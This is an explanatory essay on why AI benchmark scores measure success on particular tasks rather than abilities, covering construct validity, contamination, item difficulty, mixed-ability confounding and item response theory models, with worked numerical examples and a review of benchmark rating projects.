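# Why AI benchmarks measure tasks rather than abilities, and how mixed abilities confound their scores

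## What a benchmark score records, and what is inferred from it

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or problems with a rule for marking the answers. Research groups use the same benchmark so that they can compare their systems. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and ImageNet consists of photographs that a system must sort into categories, many of them dog breeds. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric (a way of turning many outcomes into one number) that a research community has adopted as representing some task or set of abilities. Anyone can inspect the dataset and the metric, but what they represent is a matter of interpretation, and most problems with benchmarks begin with that interpretation.

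Each question or problem in a benchmark is called an item. In the simplest case, a system gets one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and the score is the average, so 850 right answers out of 1,000 is a score of 85%. The score also depends on the test conditions, including the wording of the prompt and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory. Performance here means the success rate of one system on one set of items under one set of conditions.

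People usually run a benchmark to predict how a system will do on items outside those 1,000. They read the 85% as a forecast for similar questions, then for less similar ones, and eventually report that the model is good at reasoning. Each step needs more support than the one before it, but the score stays the same. In January 2021, after its DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and her co-authors cite this claim as an example of going from a benchmark score to a conclusion about general ability.

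### Performance and ability

An ability is a property of a system that explains and predicts its success across many tasks. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how ability differs from performance with a high jumper. If we know that she clears any bar up to two metres and reliably fails above that, we can predict that she will fail at three metres, even if she has never tried. If we know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, we can't predict how she will do at three metres, or at 1.90, without also knowing how high the bars were, because a mediocre jumper who picks low bars and a champion who picks high ones can both clear 85%.

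The height of the bar corresponds to what this field calls a demand level: how much of a given ability an item requires. It is a fact about the item, and the two metres are a fact about the athlete. The percentage mixes the two. (How exactly they combine in an average is a matter for the formulas in the next section.)

Prunty and colleagues admit that the analogy is simplistic. A high jump calls mainly for one ability, while a benchmark item may require a system to read a long passage, recall a fact and do some arithmetic, so a failure does not show which of these it could not do. A tape measure gives the height of a bar, but someone has to work out by argument or experiment how much reasoning an item requires. We also learn that a jumper can clear two metres by watching jumps, so the ability is no more directly visible than the percentage. Both summarise the same attempts, but the two-metre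 figure takes the height of the bar into account.

Prunty and colleagues think the difference matters most to someone who only wants to use the system. They argue that a weaker system whose failures depend on identifiable task demands is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because an organisation can avoid giving the weaker system work it will get wrong. With the stronger system, the organisation must either check everything or accept a risk it cannot estimate.

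### What it is to have an ability

A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. Philosophers have long suspected that "able" also describes what would happen under certain conditions. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Roughly, a model is able to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

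They build up to this with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict is weak evidence that he can, since he could have guessed. A wrong verdict in a badly lit room is weak evidence that he can't, because poor light does not take away a skill. Testing conditions affect language models too. Changing the prompt, the procedure that picks each next word, or even the way software splits up the text beforehand can raise a model's performance without changing the model.

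Kevin could also get every vase right and still lack the skill. He may remember these vases and their labels from before, or he may be sorting them by condition in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin cite a real example from 2019. McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and found that much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote items on which those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped.

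The full definition is meant to exclude such luck. It requires some set of test conditions in which the model reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. "Trying" means only that the output is best explained this way, and assumes no will or intention. To check whether an output is directed at the task, Harding and Sharadin suggest altering the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model following an earlier instruction to print 57 whatever the question also gives the right answer, but it fails the first check. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail and looks at how reliably the rest succeed.

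This test is useful but will not settle every case. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some abilities, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the second half of the check cannot be applied. If a model seldom "tries", few outputs pass the filter, and those few are weak evidence. The condition "some set of conditions" is also easy to satisfy, because one obscure prompt that brings out the skill is enough, even if no customer would ever type it. For practical decisions, Harding and Sharadin let the evaluator limit the conditions to those of the intended use, which makes the claim narrower and probably more helpful.

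Kevin's remembered vases have a close counterpart in AI called contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, which includes many benchmarks, so a model that answers a contaminated item correctly may have remembered the answer or worked it out. In work that Harding and Sharadin discuss, Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers were using to test causal reasoning. GPT-4 may still have been able to reason about causes, since a model can remember an answer that it could also have worked out, but its success on those pairs was no longer good evidence either way. Outsiders usually cannot search the training data of commercial models, so they compare scores on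 familiar items with scores on fresh ones, though there is no settled rule for how different an item must be to count as fresh.

### The operational view

On the operational view, an ability is just success on a class of tasks, with no underlying property behind it. Being able to add, for example, means getting sums right. Harding and Sharadin believe that most machine-learning practitioners work with something close to this view. Under what they call the orthodox analysis, a model can do something if there are conditions in which it does it reliably, whatever the reason.

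Two recent technical papers fit that description fairly well. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a problem as within a model's capability when the model's chance of solving it passes a set threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items. It does not count a single failure as a missing capability, because ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers could have caused the failure. So in practice, even the operational view allows that a model's result on an item may not match its ability.

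The view has considerable merit because it keeps claims close to what people have observed, and it is enough for many purposes. A firm that wants software to sort its customers' emails can test several systems on a fair sample of those emails and buy the best one without a theory of language understanding.

The difficulty is deciding what belongs to the "class of tasks". Suppose a model does well on school algebra problems and the firm now wants it to check invoices. Checking invoices resembles solving algebra problems in some respects and differs in others. Deciding which resemblances count requires a claim about what produced the model's success, and that is an ability claim. The two views make the same forecasts as long as future work comes from the same pool as the test items. Their forecasts differ when the work comes from outside that pool, and general-purpose systems constantly receive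 such work.

### Construct validity and its two failures

Psychologists had much the same argument in the 1950s about tests for people. Spiker and McCandless proposed dropping validation and compiling lists of what each test predicts. Anastasi dismissed as "pure speculation" any claim that a test measures more than the specific outcome it predicts. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) answered them in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, partly on practical grounds. They argued that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has checked the test, and lists of past correlations don't cover those situations. Knowledge about something more general, such as anxiety, helps the counsellor make those forecasts.

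Cronbach and Meehl called a general attribute of this kind a construct, meaning something the tester postulates and takes the test results to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that people say it measures. In their example, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweaty palms, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The imagined researchers therefore collect more evidence. They find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. Together, these results favor the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one, though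 none is conclusive alone and new evidence could change the conclusion.

Nobody has a trusted measure of reasoning against which to check a new one for AI, so it might seem that validation can never begin. Cronbach and Meehl answered the same worry about testing people with the example of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by whether objects felt hot or cold. The mercury column roughly agreed with touch, then proved more regular, and a physical theory later explained why. By then, people no longer used touch to check thermometers. The example gives some hope for AI, but it also shows how much work it takes to turn a rough first instrument into a reliable measure.

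Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and not to the test itself, which discussions of benchmarks often miss. On his account, it makes more sense to ask whether a high MMLU score supports a particular claim about a model than whether MMLU is valid. The answer may well differ between the claim that the model knows a lot of examinable facts and the claim that it is intelligent.

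Messick described two ways an interpretation of a test score can go wrong. Under construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the property it is meant to measure. Under construct-irrelevant variance, something other than that property affects the scores. It can lower them, as when a history test uses such difficult prose that weak readers fail questions whose answers they know, or raise them, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. Contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, raises benchmark scores in the same way but on a much larger scale.

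Both failures can occur in a single benchmark. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Its creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and narrowed them down largely for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. Raji and colleagues point out that the resulting benchmark does not test pragmatics (how meaning depends on the speakers' situation), and that every task is to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. These limits are examples of underrepresentation. They also object that GLUE mixes command of English with knowledge of the world, as if these were the same sort of thing. A model that fails such an item may lack either. This is an example of confounding, in which a score could be due to any of several abilities or test conditions and the data are not enough to tell which.

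Whether a mixture of abilities counts as a fault, however, depends on how the score is used. Messick noted that if a job requires reading as well as subject knowledge, the reading required by a knowledge test is relevant to predicting who will do the job well. A benchmark that mixes several abilities can therefore be a decent predictor for work that mixes them in the same way, and still be a poor basis for judging how much of any one ability a system has.

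### From tasks to "general" abilities

People drew modest conclusions from early benchmarks. In the 1960s, buyers used them to choose between computers. In the 1980s, researchers at IBM and at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, set up shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation, with common training data and a referee. People wanted speech transcribed, so the main worry about a speech test's validity was whether it resembled the transcription they wanted.

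Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, argued that specialised AI systems need task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well they do the job they were built for. General systems, which must cope with problems they have never met, need ability-oriented evaluation. He thought that the field used task-oriented evaluation almost exclusively, and that it often tested the engineers as much as the machine. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, for example, one could fairly say that the research team had won. Language models are general systems by this standard, and *Just aware enough* (2026) draws the same distinction for today's AI. Yet Prunty and colleagues observe that most benchmarks still group their items under task headings such as "programming" or "question answering", with no record of what each item demands.

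Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset could ever measure a general ability, and that benchmarks should go back to concrete, well-described tasks. The first claim seems too strong. They show convincingly that the creators of ImageNet and GLUE did not use a theory of vision or language to choose their items, but it doesn't follow that nobody could. Nor does a test have to contain everything to measure a general ability, just as a thermometer can measure a room's temperature without touching every part of it.

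Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, trace how later papers made stronger claims about existing benchmarks than the original papers had. Hendrycks and colleagues presented MMLU as a way to measure knowledge that a model acquires in training. BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and its harder subset, BIG-Bench Hard, were introduced without any claim about underlying abilities. The paper for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a successor, later described its predecessor as a test of "general reasoning capabilities". The paper for MMLU-Pro, an updated MMLU, listed MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard among benchmarks that measure "general intelligence", which, according to Sühr and colleagues, their creators had never claimed.

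These few quotations come from a paper that argues for a position, and claims about benchmarks have not simply grown from modest to boastful. Sühr and colleagues count ImageNet among the modest early datasets, but Raji and colleagues quote its creators claiming in 2009 that it offered the "most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Still, the MMLU and BIG-Bench cases show how a claim can grow without any new evidence about the items. Many benchmarks leave room for this because they lack an agreed definition of what they measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 benchmarks in which more than half relied on a contested definition or had none.

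## How difficulty, task mix and combined demands enter one score

A short formula describes how facts about the system and facts about the items combine in a benchmark score. Sort the items into groups so that all the items in a group make the same demands. Take the system's chance of success on each group, multiply it by that group's share of the items, and add up the results:

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

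Each P is a chance of success, and each w is the share of one kind of task in the benchmark, so the w's add up to 1. The formula gives the expected score, which is the average over many runs, and a single run will land a little above or below it. The P's depend on the system and the test conditions. The w's make up the benchmark's task distribution, which its creators fixed, deliberately or not, when they chose the items. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) write the same formula as an integral over a continuous scale of difficulty, in which each item has equal weight.

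The P's and the w's determine the score, but many different sets of P's give the same score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model could have had about an 80% chance of success on each problem, or it could have been nearly certain to solve about 80% of the problems and nearly certain to fail the rest. The average is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will solve a particular problem, even a very easy one.

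### The success curve

To say more, we need a rule that links the chance of success to ability and demand. The high jumper's chance of success drops from 1 to 0 at two metres, but real test-takers fade more gradually. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around educational testing, usually describes the fading with a logistic curve:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − d)))

Here a is the system's ability, d is the item's demand level, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Only the difference between a and d matters, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding ten to every ability and every demand leaves every forecast unchanged. When ability equals demand, the chance of success is 50%. When ability exceeds demand by one unit, the chance is 73%, by two units 88%, and by three units 95%. When demand exceeds ability by the same amounts, the chances are 27%, 12% and 5%.

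The curve is an assumption, but some AI data support it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies. Zhou and others (2024) found that success on simple tasks such as additions and anagrams fell with difficulty along a standard logistic curve, and Kwa and others (2025) found that success falls along the same curve as tasks take people longer to do. Common refinements give each item its own slope, so that some items separate strong from weak systems more sharply, or set a minimum success rate to allow for lucky guesses.

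### The same system on easy and hard items

A hypothetical system with an ability of 3 solves 88% of items at demand level 1, 73% at level 2 and 50% at level 3. If a benchmark has 50% of its items at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 20% at level 3, these groups contribute 44, 22 and 10 points, and the system scores 76%. On a second benchmark, with 20% of items at level 3, 30% at level 4 and 50% at level 5, the same system scores 24%. The score fell because the items were harder, so it would be a mistake to read the two scores as amounts of reasoning and conclude that the system had lost two-thirds of it.

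Multiple-choice formats also affect scores. If each question has four options and the system guesses blindly when it does not know the answer, 76% becomes 82% and 24% becomes 43%, so the gap between the two benchmarks shrinks from 52 points to 39. Zhou and colleagues use the term "funnelling" for this effect, in which the number of options changes how hard an item is to get right without changing the demands of working out the answer.

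Items that are too easy hide differences between systems. On items at level 1 alone, a system with an ability of 5 scores 98.2% and one with an ability of 7 scores 99.8%. At level 6 they would score 27% and 73%. The gap of 1.6 points at level 1 is real, but on a test of 100 items chance variation alone would easily cover it, and a couple of wrong answers in the marking key would do as much damage. (How many actual benchmarks are in this state is a question for a later section.)

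Sun and colleagues prove a related result about gaps in the middle of the difficulty scale. Suppose training improves a model over only one range of difficulty. If that range is no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, the improvement may fall entirely inside the gap. No statistical test on the benchmark's results can then detect the improvement more often than it would raise a false alarm, however many times the developer repeats the run. On a pure logistic curve, a rise in ability increases the chance of success at every difficulty, even if only slightly, so an improvement could not be confined to a gap. The theorem therefore matters for systems that improve unevenly.

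If one ability governs every item and the items' demands have been measured, a system's ability can be worked out from its percentage. On the first mix, for example, only an ability of 3 gives 76%. With the logistic curve above, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability in the results, so knowing which items the system got right adds nothing. Two such curves never cross, so the abler system leads on every mix of difficulties, though the lead may be 1.6 points or 46. If changing only the items lets one system overtake another, their curves must cross.

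### Two systems that swap places

When two systems are each better at a different type of item, their ranking depends on the task mix. Suppose system X solves 90% of type A items and 50% of type B items, while system Y solves 60% and 85%. On a benchmark with 70% type A and 30% type B, X leads by 78% to 67.5%. On the reverse mix, Y leads by 77.5% to 62%. The order changes when type A makes up about 54% of the items, so two research groups could choose mixes of 50/50 and 60/40, both reasonable, and report different winners.

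Comparisons between AI systems and people also depend on the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Romero and colleagues attribute part of the contradictory news about machines overtaking humans to this dependence, and to differences in which humans served as the comparison. A claim that AI has reached "human level" on a benchmark compares the AI with a particular group of people on that benchmark's mix of tasks.

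Sun and colleagues calculate how much a benchmark's mix of difficulties can distort a comparison between two systems. They measure how far the benchmark's items would have to move, on average, along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 to match the mix a user cares about. This is called the Wasserstein distance. Multiplying it by the steepest rate at which the gap between the systems changes along the scale gives the most the benchmark can misstate that gap. Suppose the gap never changes by more than 5 percentage points over a tenth of the scale, and the items would have to move by a tenth on average. The distortion is then at most 5 points, so a system that leads by more than that would still lead on the user's mix. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has a distance of 0.164 from an even spread of difficulty, which would allow a distortion of about 8 points at the same rate of change.

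The user has to know how quickly the gap changes, which is often unknown. The guarantee also covers only difficulty, so X and Y could still swap places on two benchmarks with identical spreads of difficulty if one had more algebra and the other more history. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with the simple logistic curve, on which two systems keep the same ranking at every difficulty. Difficulty can therefore reverse a ranking only where systems depart from the curve used to place the items.

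For users who cannot say what mix they want, Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread over the difficulty scale, and prove that it is the safest choice in the worst case. Any other spread gives some difficulty levels less weight, and the difference between two systems might lie at those levels. An even spread is a sensible default, but it depends on how the scale is drawn, because stretching the easy end changes which set of items is evenly spread.

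A user who does know the mix can simply weight the scores by it. The firm with the emails already has the right w's, because its sample comes from its own work. Published results can serve nearly as well if they give a separate score for each type of task. A reader who expects 30% type A work can weight X's scores of 90% and 50% by 0.3 and 0.7 to get 62%. This works as long as items within a type are alike, or at least come in the same proportions in the test and in the work. Benchmarks' type headings do not guarantee that.

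### Items that need two abilities at once

Suppose every item in a benchmark is an arithmetic problem inside a long passage of text, so a system has to understand the passage and then do the sum. One system reads the passage correctly 95% of the time and does the arithmetic correctly 60% of the time. Another has these rates reversed. If success on one part does not depend on success on the other, we can multiply the two rates, and both systems score 57%. A third system that manages 75.5% on each part gets the same score.

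The two systems have the same score but suit different work. The first will do far better than the second at summarising contracts that contain no figures. This is a clear case of confounding, and adding a thousand more items of the same kind would only make the 57% estimate more precise.

Testing reading and arithmetic separately would help distinguish the two systems. On questions that need reading but no arithmetic, the first system scores 95% and the second 60%. On bare sums, they score 60% and 95%. If the multiplication rule holds, one kind of item is enough, because dividing the first system's combined score of 57% by its reading score of 95% gives 60% for arithmetic. Including both kinds is better because the evaluator can then check the rule. If the first system scored 50% on the combined items instead of 57%, combining the two demands would be lowering its score by more than the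 separate scores predict.

The second factor can be something other than an ability, such as keeping to a required answer format. If the marking software rejects answers in any other format, keeping to the format replaces reading in the sum. The remedy is again to include some items or runs where the format cannot affect the score.

### Can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

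Multiplying the chances assumes that every ability has to suffice. Psychometricians call such models conjunctive, or noncompensatory. In a compensatory model, a surplus of one ability offsets a shortage of another. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x as an example that fits a conjunctive model, because a student who knows only fractions or only algebra can't solve it. Other tasks allow one ability to substitute for another. Prunty and colleagues suggest that someone with a poor memory for future tasks might get by with careful planning.

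In a small example from Zhou and colleagues, the prediction depends on the rule for combining abilities. A system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability falls two levels short. Under a compensatory rule, where a surplus in one ability can offset a shortfall in another, the system would probably succeed, because its third ability exceeds the demand by three levels.

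Prunty and colleagues treat averaging the margins (ability minus demand) and counting only the smallest margin as the ends of a continuum, with one adjustable number that moves the model from the first towards the second. Suppose an item demands 1 of each of two abilities. An even system with abilities of 2 and 2 has margins of 1 and 1, while an uneven system with abilities of 4 and 0 has margins of 3 and −1.

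| Rule for combining the two margins | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Average them (compensatory) | 73% | 73% |
| Halfway rule of Prunty and colleagues | 73% | 42% |
| Count only the smaller | 73% | 27% |
| Multiply the two chances of success | 53% | 26% |

The averaging rule gives the two systems the same score. The other rules lower the uneven system's score because of its weaker ability, in one case by two-thirds. Multiplication also lowers the even system's score, since that system can fail on either ability.

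There is little evidence so far on which rule fits language models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation or whether a goal is reachable. Among the statistical models they compared, a conjunctive model with two abilities correctly predicted success or failure on 86.1% of held-out answers, against 84.7% for both a one-ability model and a compensatory model with two abilities. The conjunctive model also did better than the one-ability model on measures that penalise extra parameters. Huang and colleagues infer that strength in one ability cannot fully offset weakness in the other.

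That inference goes too far. Huang and colleagues' compensatory formula adds the two abilities with equal weight on every item, so it uses only their total. This makes it equivalent to a one-ability model, and it could hardly have done better than one. A fairer comparison would use a compensatory model that lets an ability count for more on some items than on others, like the one Tamano and colleagues describe. Huang and colleagues do have some evidence, by a modest margin, that these planning problems draw on two abilities rather than one.

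Choosing the wrong rule mainly distorts the estimates for unusual test-takers. Tamano and colleagues review simulations in which the answers followed a conjunctive rule but the analyst used a compensatory one. The average error was small, particularly when the two skills were closely correlated. But Buchholz and Hartig found in 2018 that the compensatory model badly underestimated the strong skill of test-takers with one strong and one weak skill. These people fail items because of the weak skill, but the model assumes the strong skill can make up for it, so it accounts for the failures by lowering its estimate of the strong skill. Tamano and colleagues add that the estimates are slightly too high for people with middling levels of both skills. If the same holds for AI, a wrong rule will cause the largest errors for systems with uneven skills, where separate estimates would be most useful.

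Conjunctive models are also harder to fit, because each item needs a separate difficulty for each ability. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), a study of a physics test for students, reports that this doubled the number of parameters and that the estimation never converged.

### When the abilities can be told apart

Reading and arithmetic could be separated in the earlier example because it was possible to write items that needed one ability without the other. Cognitive diagnosis, a family of methods from educational testing, makes this requirement precise. It starts from a table called the Q-matrix, which has a row for each item and a column for each ability. Each entry is 1 if the item needs the ability and 0 if it does not.

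| Item | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | 1 | 0 |
| Multiply 23 by 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Solve a long word problem | 1 | 1 |

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability of the DINA Model*, study the simplest conjunctive version, in which a test-taker either has an ability or lacks it. Those who have every ability an item requires get it right unless they slip, and the others get it wrong unless they guess correctly. Gu and Xu prove that the results determine the slip rates, the guess rates and the share of test-takers with each combination of abilities only if the table of which abilities each item requires meets three conditions. First, for each ability, at least one item must require only that ability. Second, at least three items must require each ability. Third, after setting aside one single-ability item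 for each ability, no two columns of the remaining table may be identical.

Gu and Xu's simulated example shows how little a large sample helps when a condition fails. Ten items test two abilities. One item needs only the first, one needs only the second, and eight need both, so the columns for the two abilities are identical across those eight. With 100,000 simulated test-takers, two quite different sets of estimates fit the answers exactly equally well. In one, people who lack the necessary ability guess each of the first two items right about 20% of the time. In the other, they guess the first right 32% of the time and the second 5%. The true rate was 20% for both, but nobody could learn that from the answers, even with another million test-takers. By their conditions, adding one more item that needs only the first ability would make it possible.

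The number of items can be small if they require the right combinations of abilities. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) puts the theoretical minimum for eight abilities at twelve items, even when the analyst must also work out from the answers which abilities each item requires.

When demands are graded rather than marked as one or zero, they must vary at least partly independently across items to separate the abilities. If passages and sums always get harder together, a failure on any item could come from either. The evaluator needs some items with hard passages and easy sums, and others with easy passages and hard sums. The two demands can be correlated, but fewer items can separate the abilities as the correlation approaches 1. Compensatory models need more than this. If two abilities add up in the same proportions on every item, varying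 the difficulty never separates them, so the test must include items that leave one ability out or draw on the two in different proportions.

Prunty and colleagues rated the demands of about 19,500 items from existing benchmarks and found that items that demanded a lot of one ability tended to demand a lot of the others as well. They merged sixteen abilities into eight because the data were insufficient to separate all sixteen. To test whether even eight could be recovered, they invented twenty systems with known abilities, simulated their answers, and estimated the abilities from those answers.

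Under the compensatory rule, true and estimated levels of object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) correlated at 0.89. Only 36% of the items demanded this ability, which left many items without it for comparison. For integrating information, which every item demanded to some degree, the correlation was 0.61. It rose to 0.83 under the halfway rule, which was one reason Prunty and colleagues adopted that rule. They acknowledge that the test is circular, because the same rule produced the simulated answers and analysed them. It therefore shows what an analyst could recover if real systems followed the rule, but not whether they do.

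The arbitrary zero point is also a problem. When each simulated system had its own baseline, the estimates captured its relative strengths and weaknesses but barely recovered its overall level, with a correlation of 0.12. Using the same baseline for all the systems raised the correlation to 0.98.

Someone also has to fill in the table of skills each item requires. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that experts cannot do this by hand for growing collections of thousands of items. *SkillEval* (2026) describes using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which listed an average of 2.9 skills per item for 9,523 items. That average is weak evidence of how many skills the items require, because the instructions specified two to four. The model also produced 13,276 differently worded skills, more than there were items, and no set of answers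 could separate that many abilities. The labels would need to be merged before the table could be of much use in measuring abilities.

### Ten sums in one item

An item can become harder without demanding more of any ability. Suppose a system gets simple sums right 95% of the time, and an item counts as correct only if every sum in it is right. If the errors are independent, the system will get a ten-sum item right 60% of the time and a twenty-sum item right 36% of the time, even though the individual sums are no harder.

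An analyst who fitted the logistic curve to these results would wrongly conclude that the bundle demands 2.5 units more arithmetic than a single sum, because a 95% success rate puts the system's ability 2.9 units above the demand and a 60% rate puts it only 0.4 units above. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of bundling amalgamation and consider it a recurrent trick for making benchmarks harder. They rate an item's volume on a separate scale so that a long item isn't mistaken for one that demands more ability.

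How far the score falls depends on whether the errors occur together. A system that makes errors independently on each sum will score near 60%. One that misunderstands part of a problem's layout will tend to get several sums wrong together, so it will score higher on the bundle, up to 95% if the sums are always all right or all wrong.

Bundling is useful when every answer must be right. Two systems that get single sums right 99% and 95% of the time are only four points apart, but on bundles of ten they score 90% and 60%. For someone who needs error-free ten-line invoices, the bundle is a better test than the single sum. But it is a mistake to report the 60% as a measure of how well the second system can add.

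### When abilities rise together

The flips and ties so far all depended on systems having different strengths. Suppose instead that three systems have chances of 60%, 80% and 95% on the reading part, and the same on the arithmetic part. On the combined items they score 36%, 64% and 90%. Their order is the same on reading alone, on arithmetic alone, and on any mixture of the three kinds of item. A system that is at least as good as another on every ability cannot fall behind it on any mix, under either the conjunctive or the compensatory rule. In that case confounding has little effect on the ranking, and someone who wants only the best system available can use the average score alone.

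Abilities may also rise together in language models, since Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that model size dominates the common factors behind benchmark scores. Whether they do depends on the evidence on correlations. Even if they do, only the ranking of systems is reliable. The middle system's drop from 80% to 64% doesn't show which part to improve, and a user with purely verbal work would get a forecast that is 16 points too low.

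With such a group of systems, nobody has reason to suspect that the items mix two abilities either. Gu and Xu assume in their proof that every combination of abilities occurs among the test-takers, but no system here is strong in one ability and weak in the other. A developer then releases a system that reads correctly 98% of the time and does arithmetic correctly 50% of the time. It scores 49% on the combined items, well below the middle system, even though it is the best reader of the four.

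## What benchmark items require: reviews and item-by-item ratings

A score doesn't show whether a benchmark mixes reading with arithmetic, or whether its items are all about equally hard. Finding out requires examining the items, or at least what their creators wrote about them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier, examined what the creators wrote.

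They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six major conferences on machine learning and language processing for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out those that did not fit, and 29 experts went through the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. An expert then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, such as how it defined what it measured and where the items came from. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement between reviewers was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are rough.

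About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, though Bean and colleagues considered nearly half of those definitions contested.

A benchmark's items are a sample of the many its creators could have used. Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined pool. About 12% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be available, and another 27% did so in part. Such datasets can omit relevant items. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on AIME questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles large, awkward numbers, though the creators of a benchmark that uses them may not have meant to leave such numbers out.

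Bean and colleagues advise benchmark creators to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". The ability most often mixed in is instruction-following. About 21% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a strict notation for data, and a model that can produce the right answer may still fail by misplacing a bracket. Complex instructions can also lower the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, so part of the gap between them may not reflect the ability the benchmark is named for. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries. If an item requires facts that it is not meant to test, the evaluator should first check whether the model can supply them. These checks are practical for formats and facts, but Bean and colleagues admit that in common-sense reasoning it is difficult to separate the reasoning from the knowledge.

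The reviewers judged papers, though, and a paper with an excellent definition of reasoning can come with items that mostly test reading.

### Rating the items themselves

Zhou and colleagues rated the items one by one in a project called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They released it in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. It covers 16,108 text-only items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of which came from the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences.

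Each item has ratings on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover kinds of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover things that make an item harder without calling on any particular ability. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item, or one like it, has appeared in books, in tests or on the web, so a low rating is a sign of possible contamination. A separate scale gives the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 for a question with four options.

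The 18 scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5+. A rubric describes each level in words and gives three example items. The levels are meant to reflect how large a group of people would have to be to almost certainly include someone who could solve the item. At level 3 the group is roughly 1,000 people, and each further level makes it ten times larger. The ratings may not meet this aim, because the rater works from the descriptions and examples and has no human results to consult.

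Zhou and colleagues illustrate the scales with a puzzle from psychology. Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, you have to distinguish where she thinks the marble is from where it actually is. The puzzle might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question about what follows if all A are B, some B are C and no C are D might get a 4 for logic and a 0 for modelling minds.

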